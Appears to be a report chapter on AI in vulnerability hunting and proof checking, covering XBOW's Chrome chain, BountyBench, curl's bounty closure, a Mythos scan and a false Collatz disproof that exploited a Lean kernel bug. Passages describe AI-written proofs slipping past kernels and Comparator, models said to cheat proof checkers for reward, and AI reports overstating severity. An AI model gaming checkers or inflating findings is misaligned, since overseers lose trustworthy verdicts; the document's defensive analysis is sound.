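XBOW's next major bounty paid far more money for far fewer flaws. In August 2026 its researchers used AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to combine three unknown bugs in Google's Chrome browser into an attack that could run code on a Windows computer. The user only had to load a web page. Google confirmed and fixed the bugs and paid $250,000, its highest reward for a single report. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes this as the first full-chain reward at that level under rules Google introduced in April.

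This answers the complaint that XBOW could find only simple flaws, at least when its researchers and AI work together. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents searched the source code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the attack. People chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW for two of the bugs, again without crediting a model.

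The headline figure of six days leaves out earlier work. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome attack had taken two months. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a team of four would have needed six to nine months before language models. XBOW put the AI charges for the six days at about $40,000, excluding salaries and the earlier work. One version of the attack relied on a bug that Google already knew about, but the team had a replacement ready.

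### What a payout measures

A bounty costs the buyer money, so $250,000 from Google is better evidence of importance than several hundred accepted reports in unpaid programmes. The size of a bounty is much less useful for measuring difficulty, because the buyer sets it according to its budget, the programme's scope and the damage an attack could do.

Chrome rewards don't closely track effort. Cimpanu (2025) reports in *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* that Google paid a bug hunter that amount for a single escape from the browser's sandbox. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes an attack that combined five Chrome flaws, took three months of part-time work with several AI tools, and earned $117,000 in total. XBOW's six-day attack earned more than twice as much. Google based each reward on what the attack could reach under the rules at the time.

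Bounties may also fall as AI improves. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that routine findings will become harder to earn money from, because programmes have less reason to pay for bugs that automated tools find easily. If a system finds twice as many cross-site scripting flaws but the bounty for each halves, its earnings stay the same.

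HackerOne's total payments to researchers rose 26% year over year in the first half of 2026, but that could reflect better tools, more hackers or more generous programmes. The number of programmes that invite reports on AI products also doubled in two years, which gave hackers more to find.

### BountyBench

A benchmark can keep the bounty prices but use a set list of targets. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems for which organisations had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. They rebuilt each vulnerable system and wrote a working attack and a fix for each flaw, which could take tens of hours.

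The benchmark has three tasks. In Detect, an AI agent gets the code and a running system and must find a flaw without being told what it is. In Exploit, the agent gets the details of a known flaw and must attack it. In Patch, it must repair the flaw without breaking the software. Detect is closest to bounty hunting. Zhang and colleagues pass an agent's attack in Detect if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on at least one repaired version, which ties the success to a particular flaw.

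One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete another customer's project. To count as successful, an attack must delete the project in the vulnerable version but fail once the code checks who owns it. The agent can also pass Detect by disrupting the system in ways the benchmark monitors, such as taking the server down. Otherwise, it gets no credit for finding a flaw that isn't on the benchmark's list, although a real bounty programme might well pay for one.

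Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents in 2025, with up to three attempts per task. OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model did best on Detect, finding 12.5% of the flaws (five of 40, worth $3,720). A custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on Exploit with 67.5%. Two versions of Codex CLI each repaired 90% of the flaws.

Agents with the same success rate could have very different dollar totals. Three agents each solved 5% of the Detect tasks, but their totals were $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. The highest Patch total, $14,422 for 36 repairs, was less than half the largest single bounty. An agent's total therefore depends heavily on whether it solves a few tasks with large bounties, so the success rate is the steadier measure of ability.

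These results are now mainly of historical interest. In July, *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reported that its system detected 44 of 46 flaws (96%) in a later version of BountyBench. Antiproof uses language models to write reusable detectors for known kinds of flaw, runs them on the code, and then tries to prove that each suspected flaw is exploitable.

The rise from 12.5% to 96% overstates the progress because the two studies scored detection differently. The 2025 agents had to produce a working attack within three attempts, while the 96% is recall, the share of known flaws that Antiproof detected. Newer models may also have been trained on the original bounty reports, since Zhang and colleagues chose mostly flaws disclosed in 2024 and 2025. In their study, $7,920 of the $9,700 that all the agents together earned on Detect came from flaws disclosed after their models'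 training data ended.

Shakevsky and colleagues also ran Antiproof on 50 widely used systems that had no list of answers. It produced 510 automated proofs that a flaw was exploitable. The team had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE assignments by the time of the paper.

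## The closing of curl's paid bug bounty

The curl project, which makes free software for transferring data over the internet, paid outsiders for reports of security flaws from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, announced the end of the payments in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and blamed a flood of invalid reports, many of them written with AI. Four months later, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one unpaid report a day, and the reports were better than ever.

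Over about two years, the share of reports that proved valid fell from above 15% to below 5% and then recovered, while AI models kept improving throughout. That share is therefore a poor measure of what AI can do. It also depends on who sends reports, what they hope to gain and how the maintainers distinguish a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

### The paid years

The project first paid rewards out of donations. In 2021 it joined the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by large software companies, which took over most of the cost. Curl's security team alone still decided which reports were valid. A mistaken payment would therefore have made more work for the team and damaged its credibility, but most of the money would have come from the fund.

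By January 2024, the team had received 415 reports. It had confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed 77 as ordinary bugs or similar. The remaining two-thirds were neither, but Stenberg wrote that rubbish reports had rarely wasted much time because the team could spot them quickly.

AI made invalid reports harder to spot. On 28 December 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. The report was detailed, written in proper English, and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the overflow, then spent part of the day asking questions and getting invented answers before he closed the report.

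Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, as of early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's submissions were genuine. When he closed the programme, he put the rate since the start of 2025 below 5%. In total, the bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of roughly $1,150 each.

AI may not explain the whole decline. In July 2025 Stenberg classed about 20% of submissions as "AI slop", meaning obviously machine-written junk. If 100 reports include 5 valid ones and 20 that are slop, removing the slop raises the valid share only to about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who had hidden its use better. He also thought researchers might have found most of the easy flaws in the first five years.

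### What a weak report costs, and who pays

The maintainers' cost depends on how long a report takes to check and how many reports are valid:

*hours per valid flaw = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are valid*

If each report takes two hours of the maintainers' time, they spend 40 hours per valid report when 5% are valid and four hours when 50% are. Two hours is near the low end for curl. By Stenberg's account, three or four people dealt with each report and each spent 30 minutes to three hours on it, which adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours. Some of those people had only about three hours a week for curl.

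Suppose a valid report earns its submitter $1,000. A researcher who values the work of writing one at $200 needs a 20% chance of success to break even. Somebody who gets an AI tool to write it for $1 needs only a 0.1% chance. At that rate, the maintainers would spend 2,000 hours on 1,000 reports to find one valid flaw, while the submitter would break even.

Penalties did little to change this, because a newcomer who lost reputation points on HackerOne could open another account. People often suggested charging a submission fee and refunding it for valid reports. With a $20 fee, the AI user in the example would need a success rate of about 2% to break even, twenty times as high as before. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would deter some people with real findings.

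Removing the prize changes who submits. In a hypothetical case, curl receives 200 reports, 20 from careful researchers and 180 from people hoping for easy money. Half of the careful reports are valid and none of the others are, so the valid share is 10 in 200, or 5%. If all the prize-seekers leave, the share rises to 50% without any change in anybody's tools. If half of the careful researchers also leave, the share is still 50%, but curl learns of five flaws instead of ten. Stenberg knew that he might lose some skilled professionals and thought the loss might be worth accepting.

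Without a payment, an accepted report also gives less information about a flaw's importance. Curl's current policy rules out rewards and rejects CVSS scores as a broken system, so the only indication of importance in curl's entries is one of four labels, from low to critical.

### Better reports without a prize

When the payments ended, curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports became less frequent, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February that some slop was still arriving and that the change of platform might have caused the drop. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, partly because GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports. Curl publishes every report it has dealt with, so outsiders can count the invalid ones as well as the valid ones.

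From March, the reports improved sharply. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that almost every report now used AI to some degree.

| Period | Cash prize | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the bounty to January 2024 | Yes | 415 in total | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | Yes | About two a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

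Stenberg doesn't credit the end of the bounty for the trend. When a reader asked what the project had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which a decision at curl can't explain. The volume of reports also reached new highs after the payments ended, so many people were willing to report flaws for free.

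It is also uncertain how much the bounty contributed to the earlier flood of reports. HackerOne's figures showed that curl's report volume rose while volumes were flat or falling slightly at other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails. Paying a bounty clearly wasn't enough to cause the flood, though it may have been necessary. Stenberg said he didn't know why curl had suffered more than the others.

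The reports got better, but there were more of them, so the work did not shrink. Suppose curl got 15 reports a month in 2025 and 30 a month in May 2026, roughly in line with Stenberg's description, and that each took two hours. If 5% of the reports were valid in 2025 and 15% in May 2026, the time spent per valid flaw would fall from 40 hours to about 13, but the monthly total would double from 30 hours to 60. Each confirmed flaw also needs a patch, a public advisory and an investigation of when the bug first appeared. By late May Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

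The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. It feared a surge of reports on reopening, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 8 August that only seven had arrived in the first week, one of them valid. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, so that more people can help assess them.

The team has also raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says it now more often classes far-fetched problems as "just a bug". It can't dismiss minor flaws altogether, because someone else could then assign a CVE record through the appeals process. The stricter bar will lower the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, even if the reports stay the same.

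By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the 87 the paid programme had produced in nearly seven years. The totals aren't fully comparable, because the 87 came from bounty reports and the 81 include flaws found in other ways, such as audits. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that AI-assisted reporting is mostly junk.

### Mythos's five findings

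Curl was also one of the first outside projects to publish its own assessment of Anthropic's Mythos. Stenberg had been offered access through the Linux Foundation but never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. The report he received on 6 May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

After several hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed one of the five vulnerabilities claimed in the Mythos report and rated it low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives that described limitations already covered in curl's documentation. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

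Over the previous eight to ten months, the curl project had used several AI tools, mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. They had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVE records. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than these tools, and concluded that the excitement about it was "primarily marketing". But he wrote that AI-powered analysers were significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional ones.

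Curl is an informative test because its maintainers had no stake in Mythos, published their verdict and had already tried rival tools on the same code. Like OpenSSL, it is a heavily reviewed, hard target. Stenberg acknowledged, however, that the earlier tools had more easy bugs to find because they went first. SecurityWeek reported the view that the result reflected curl's strong security more than Mythos's limitations. The sample is also small, since one valid finding out of five is consistent with an underlying rate of valid findings from about 1% to 72%.

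There were more flaws to find, which weakens the strong-security explanation. In his weekly email of 12 June, Stenberg said eighteen vulnerabilities were awaiting publication. Many were probably already in the code when Mythos scanned it. In October, Stenberg credited AISLE with 35 curl CVE records in total, more than any other group or person. The single Mythos scan, with instructions chosen by one unnamed person, evidently missed many flaws, but it doesn't show what Mythos would have found with more attempts.

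Anthropic's later work on curl complicates the verdict further. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find a flaw that Stenberg called one of curl's worst in a long time. During some uploads, curl kept using memory after releasing it, which could in theory let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. The project rated the flaw high and released the fix about two weeks early. Stenberg (2026) noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. The flaw was in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol that the May report had listed as covered, so Mythos missed it if it already existed in May.

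On 5 November, after curl had signed up for regular scans, the same service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five (11%), all of low severity. It classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three as not bugs at all. The remaining finding was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

These results help explain the gap between Anthropic's true positive rate of over 90%, which counts any real bug, and curl's much lower rate, which counts only flaws that endanger users. In the November batch, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were real bugs. Both rates can be accurate, but a maintainer who expects 45 vulnerabilities and gets five will feel misled. Stenberg summarized the reports as high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

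### Other bounty programmes in 2026

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also stopped taking submissions, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing and storage software, had run a paid programme since 2017 but suspended it because of "AI-generated illegitimate reports". Techzine reports that submissions made before 22 April still fell under the old rules. Nextcloud continues to fix valid flaws and credit their finders.

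Bugcrowd said in March that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It attributed much of this to novices who didn't check what their AI tools produced, and to automated systems that sent reports in bulk. Curl's reports improved that same month. The contrast fits the idea that cash attracts weak reports, since curl had stopped paying and Bugcrowd's customers had not. It isn't a controlled comparison, though, because Bugcrowd serves many companies with very different software.

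Some companies kept paying bounties. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company has paid for 1,343 (19%) of the 7,091 submissions received since December 2017. One report of a made-up flaw was so convincing that Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce it.

Bugcrowd responded by restricting users who send many invalid reports. It bans accounts that farm submissions and can suspend a user for 30 days after ten consecutive invalid reports. In May it began to require proof of identity for submissions to its managed bounty programmes. It also caps the number of open reports for users with poor records. In the earlier example, the AI user could send 1,000 reports at almost no risk. With a verified identity and a cap on open reports, that person would soon have to choose which reports were worth sending.

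### AI triage and the independence of the verdict

Platforms have also started using AI to handle the volume of reports. In *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, Bugcrowd says that its AI sets priorities, finds duplicates and sends reports to the right people. HackerOne offers "agentic validation", in which AI agents help customers check findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

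When AI only sorts incoming bug reports, a person still decides whether to accept each one. But the sorting can affect the record, because if the software wrongly marks a valid report as a duplicate, that person may never see it.

Sophos proposes a more automatic check, in which software would start a clean copy of the product, run the submitted attack and test whether it worked before anyone read the report. This would have shown that the flaw its engineers spent a weekend on was invented. The same AI model could write the report and set up the test, as long as it can't alter the product or the criterion for success, because the result depends on how the product behaves.

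Such a test would help much less with curl's recent reports. Anthropic supplied code to reproduce its 45 findings, and most of the bugs were real, so automatic replay would probably have passed many of the 36 that curl classed as just bugs. The difficult part was judging whether a bug could harm anyone in realistic use, which required people who knew how applications use curl.

If a language model answers that question and nobody reviews its answer, the verdict is less independent. Suppose the checking model normally accepts 50 of every 1,000 false reports. If the reports come from a model that has similar training and makes similar mistakes, the checker might accept 300. The registry would then record agreement between two similar systems as independent confirmation.

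Bug bounty decisions can also stop being an independent test when developers train on them. Bugcrowd linked some of the accounts behind its March surge to security organisations that appeared to be sending thin reports from multiple accounts and using the accept-or-reject decisions to train AI systems. A system trained this way might get better at finding flaws, or it might just learn what Bugcrowd's reviewers tend to accept. A high acceptance rate on Bugcrowd afterwards would not show which had happened. A fairer test would use a programme whose decisions were not part of the training.

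Curl publishes the reports it rejects, so anybody can read one and argue that the team got it wrong. Commercial platforms often can't publish their customers' reports, but they could disclose how many reports AI closed without a person reading them. They could also have people recheck a random sample of those reports and publish how many were valid.

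## The false Collatz disproof that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for nearly a century. An AI system helped write it. The disproof was false, but Lean accepted it because it exploited an error in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides which proofs to accept. It also passed an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker.

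Curl's maintainers had to judge each bug report themselves, whereas Lean checks proofs automatically. Its results don't depend on anyone's patience or expertise, but a bug in Lean can make them wrong.

### A very small theorem

A theorem in Lean has two parts, a formal statement and a proof term. Here is one about any two claims, p and q:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
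```

The first line is the statement that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The second line is the proof term, a function that takes a proof h of "p and q" and returns a new pair made of its second half and its first half. The kernel determines that h.2 is a proof of q and h.1 is a proof of p, so the pair is a proof of "q and p", as the statement requires. If the halves were still in their original order, the kernel would find a proof of p where it needed a proof of q and reject the theorem.

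Long proofs work the same way, with far bigger terms. People and AI systems usually build these terms with tactics, which are programs that search for the next steps and assemble the term. A faulty tactic shouldn't be able to get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished term. This is why Lean's designers try to keep the kernel small. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as having only the minimum machinery needed for Lean's logical language.

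An author who hasn't finished a proof can write "sorry" in place of the missing part. Lean will then accept, with a warning, even the statement that 1 = 2. The warning is easy to miss if the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem uses, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom, or unproved assumption, behind a theorem. A "sorry" in the proof or in any result it depends on shows up in that list.

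According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a finished proof should depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones. Propext makes two claims equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Classical.choice picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty. The theorem above needs none of them. If a proof depends on any other axiom, the result is only as reliable as that axiom, and a dishonest author could have added the conclusion itself as an axiom.

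### What a checked proof takes on trust

Lean is the strictest of the five registries because it checks every step and gives everyone the same verdict. Referees skip steps that look routine, and maintainers can disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. Anyone with the files can also rerun Lean's check, even years later.

Anyone relying on a Lean proof still has to trust some things, including Lean's logic. Earlier work had shown that Lean's rules are free of contradiction if and only if the same is true of standard set theory extended with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets too large for the usual axioms to prove that they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further and show that the two systems prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, a language for claims about whole numbers and sets of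 whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture can be stated in this language, so a valid Lean disproof of it would mean that the extended set theory can disprove it too.

The formal statement also has to mean what readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number.

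Finally, the kernel has to follow the logic correctly. The kernel is ordinary software and can have errors, as can the software it runs on, and Lean accepted the false Collatz disproof because of a failure at this step.

### Three days in July

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. If the number is even, the procedure halves it, and if it is odd, the procedure multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. It then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A true disproof would show that some number never does, because its sequence grows without limit or gets stuck in a loop that doesn't include 1.

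Kumar's files contained no "sorry". On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan cut the argument down to a short proof of False, the statement that Lean defines as untrue, and reported the error. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same error could have led Lean to accept a proof of the Collatz conjecture as easily as a disproof.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after the bug report. A colleague reviewed the fix, and they released it in Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

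Nanoda's acceptance was more surprising, because Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in a different programming language so that a mistake in Lean's own code would be unlikely to appear there too. The two checkers had unrelated errors. The official kernel left out a check that nanoda performed, and nanoda left out a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, and a fix was available, about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy of nanoda that accepted the disproof was a week old and lacked the fix.

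Kumar thinks this timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, who reviewed the repair, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such errors had only just become available. Either way, the episode is better evidence of what AI can do in software security than in mathematics. The kernel error has its own CVE record, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026).

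De Moura's main conclusion was that this was "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The developers therefore had to correct some code and not the logic. The distinction is less comforting to anyone who relied on the verdict, because they were relying on the code.

De Moura also concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a separate error in each program, but that people must keep both programs up to date. He rejected a proposal to restrict metaprogramming, the use of programs inside Lean to construct definitions and proofs. The false disproof depended on metaprogramming because Lean's normal front end would have caught the faulty part, whereas a metaprogram can bypass the front end and send material straight to the kernel. De Moura replied that an attacker could also tamper with Lean's stored files, so the kernel has to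 reject bad input whatever its source. He is surely right. The need for metaprogramming also means that a mathematician writing ordinary Lean would have been very unlikely to hit the error by accident.

### Comparator

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. The AI need not intend to deceive anyone, because if it keeps trying until Lean accepts its output, it may come across an error in Lean before it finds a proof.

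For such proofs the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The Lean FRO originally developed it for a series of AI mathematics competitions, in which entrants have an obvious reason to look for loopholes. The person who wants the proof first writes a "challenge" file with the formal statement and a "sorry" where the proof should go. The other side supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a full proof. Comparator then works in five steps, as Lean's *Comparator* page explains:

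1. It builds both files in a sandbox, so that code hidden in the solution can't alter the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the results to a plain format that contains no running code.
3. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, usually the standard three.
5. It replays the solution through the kernel, and through additional kernels if the user asks for them.

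The third step blocks redefined terms, but it can't help if the challenge is badly written. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, another old problem about whole numbers. All six kernel checks on Comparator's public website accepted a proof of that version.

A similar gap exists when a challenge asks the solver to fill in a definition. Suppose the task is to replace a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the answer is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A solver could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof would be trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its developers say somebody or something else must always check such answers.

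### More kernels, and a test suite for them

In July, the two well-known alternatives to the official kernel were nanoda and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes lean4lean as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one, and reports that it can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library, but runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro also set out to prove mathematically that lean4lean's code follows Lean's logic. But lean4lean had the same error as the official kernel, because its code for handling the relevant definitions was ported from there. The proof did not yet cover that code, and de Moura thinks that completing it would have exposed the error.

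The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite that runs every checker on the same valid and invalid proofs. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, then by speed. After the Collatz case, the developers added the new trick to the suite. Any kernel that repeats the mistake will now publicly fail that test, but a test suite mostly catches errors that somebody has already thought of.

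| Defence | Would it have stopped the disproof in July? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "sorry" | No | The files contained none |
| Comparator with the official kernel only | No | The error worked there too |
| Comparator with the week-old nanoda | No | That version had its own error |
| Comparator with the current nanoda | Yes | Its developer had fixed that error |
| lean4lean | Probably not | It shared the official kernel's error |
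| Lean Kernel Arena | No | The test for this error came afterwards |

The second row is the most serious because Comparator was the recommended protection against dishonest proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the error could be exploited even through Comparator. Nanoda was optional at the time. The Lean FRO has since turned it on by default on Comparator's website, and the manual now recommends using several kernels to check a possibly malicious proof.

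How much does each additional kernel help? Let *q* be the chance that a given kernel has an exploitable error of its own, and *s* the chance that all the kernels share one. If the separate errors are independent, then for *k* kernels:

*chance that some false proof can pass all of them = s + (1 − s) × q^k*

With made-up values of 10% for *q* and 0.5% for *s*, the chance is about 10.5% with one kernel, 1.5% with two and 0.6% with three. Adding two more kernels barely changes it, because almost all the remaining risk comes from shared errors. A kernel that copies part of another one, as lean4lean did, adds less protection than an independent kernel would. The formula also assumes an opponent who can find whatever errors exist, so even one kernel does much better than this against honest mistakes.

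### The errors of that summer

The Collatz disproof was one of several cases involving kernel errors within about five weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes an earlier error, which Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), which covers the release of 21 August, records more.

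| Repair announced | Problem in the official kernel | Known role of AI | Outside protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing safeguard against incomplete terms | Helped to find it | Comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | Missing check used in the Collatz disproof | Helped to write the disproof | The current nanoda did not share the error |
| 1 August | Several programming mistakes | Found them | nanoda caught them all |
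| 21 August | Faulty reuse of earlier comparisons | Found it and wrote two attacks | nanoda caught both |
| 21 August | Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | Wrote an attack | nanoda accepted a false proof |
| 21 August | Memory corruption on machines with plenty of free memory | None stated | nanoda was not affected |

In the Collatz case, two programs had different errors, and updating one of them was enough to block the false proof. The fifth row is the important exception, because a single false proof got past both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean would have rejected it. In July, nanoda was sound where lean4lean failed, and in August the reverse was apparently true, which is a good practical argument for using more than two checkers.

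Parts of Lean outside the kernel also had errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an error the security firm found in Lean's text-handling code while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean 4.33.1, the version with all the August repairs, displayed its usual blue check marks next to an implausibly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

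Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that people have also found such errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### Were the checkers unsafe, or are they getting safer?

Paulson still thinks that Lean's design is partly to blame. Lean stores a complete proof term for each theorem so that other programs can check it. Isabelle uses an older approach, in which the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating theorems, so it doesn't need to keep the whole proof. Paulson thinks that stored proofs use a lot of memory and that systems built around them end up with too much in the kernel. He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed.

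That was on 30 July. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake Selsam had found by then. This answers much of Paulson's objection, but not all of it. In those cases, people were looking for errors in the official kernel and then tried the resulting false proofs on nanoda. Nobody seems to have learned of an error because two kernels disagreed about a proof that somebody believed. De Moura argues for storing proofs because a separate program, running in isolation, can then repeat the check without trusting anything that produced them. That seems worth the memory for AI-generated proofs, because the AI is what people don't want to trust.

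The summer's events still support the pessimistic reading in one respect. Before July, a careful person could have checked a proof with Comparator and an independent kernel and considered it settled, but those checks were not reliable against a proof written to exploit them.

The case for optimism is that the errors were already there, and AI systems helped people find and remove them. The developers also did more than patch the errors. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would come with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones. Claude wrote the first new kernel, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction. A programming slip like the one behind the Collatz disproof should therefore be impossible in con-leche. The other new kernel, con-ron, translates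 con-leche into Rust and has its own proof that it follows con-leche's method. It protects against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and an error in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. But somebody who spent the summer studying such errors would have had to miss that the proof exploited one. The proof also assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, as all of Lean's results effectively do.

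Con-leche can also help estimate how much damage the old kernel errors did. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems in mathlib, and con-leche can check them all in about 100 seconds. Journals can't recheck their back issues nearly that fast. If a false theorem had entered mathlib through one of the kernel errors, con-leche should have rejected it. This is good evidence that the errors did little or no harm to the library that most Lean proofs rely on, although it doesn't cover the much larger amount of AI-generated Lean code elsewhere.

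Lean's checkers were therefore less safe against hostile proofs than people believed in June, but by October they were safer than they had ever been. It is harder to tell how many errors remain. As with CVE records, the number found depends on how hard people look, so a month with few new reports is weak evidence that few errors are left. It would be more convincing if stronger models searched repeatedly and found none.

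There is also reason to expect more attempts. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a public bet about future errors of this kind, one bettor argues that companies have a strong financial motive to train models on Lean proofs and that such training consistently produces models that cheat. A false proof that the checker accepts earns a model the same reward as a real one. The bettor adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the errors it reported by looking for them.

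### Famous and obscure claims

A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was unlikely to survive for long. Extensive computer searches had found no counterexample, so any disproof would have drawn wide attention, and experts would have wanted to know which number never reached 1 or how the argument worked without identifying one. Somebody reduced this disproof to a bare contradiction in three days.

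Suppose each competent reader of a flawed Lean proof has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw. With 100 independent readers, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. But a technical lemma in a large batch of AI-generated results may not have even one competent reader.

The lemma may also be true. A kernel exploit works equally well on true and false statements, so a model could use it to "prove" a true statement it couldn't prove honestly. There would be no counterexample or contradictory theorem to reveal the fake proof. It would do little harm to mathematics, but it would inflate any measure of the model's ability based on counting checked proofs.

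Automatic rechecking is the best protection because it doesn't depend on anybody finding the theorem interesting. When developers repair a kernel, they can rerun old proofs, and any that relied on the error will fail. A script can recheck ten thousand obscure proofs overnight if they are small enough, while Hales, Xena and other commentators can debate a famous theorem in public.

Size is the main obstacle. Xena reports that compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external kernels does not scale that far and will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed.

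## AI solutions to Erdős problems and the count of failed attempts

A proof that Lean accepts may still answer a question that somebody settled decades ago, and it doesn't show how many other problems the AI system failed to solve. Both issues came up repeatedly with the Erdős problems, a public list of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős that became a popular test for AI systems in 2025.

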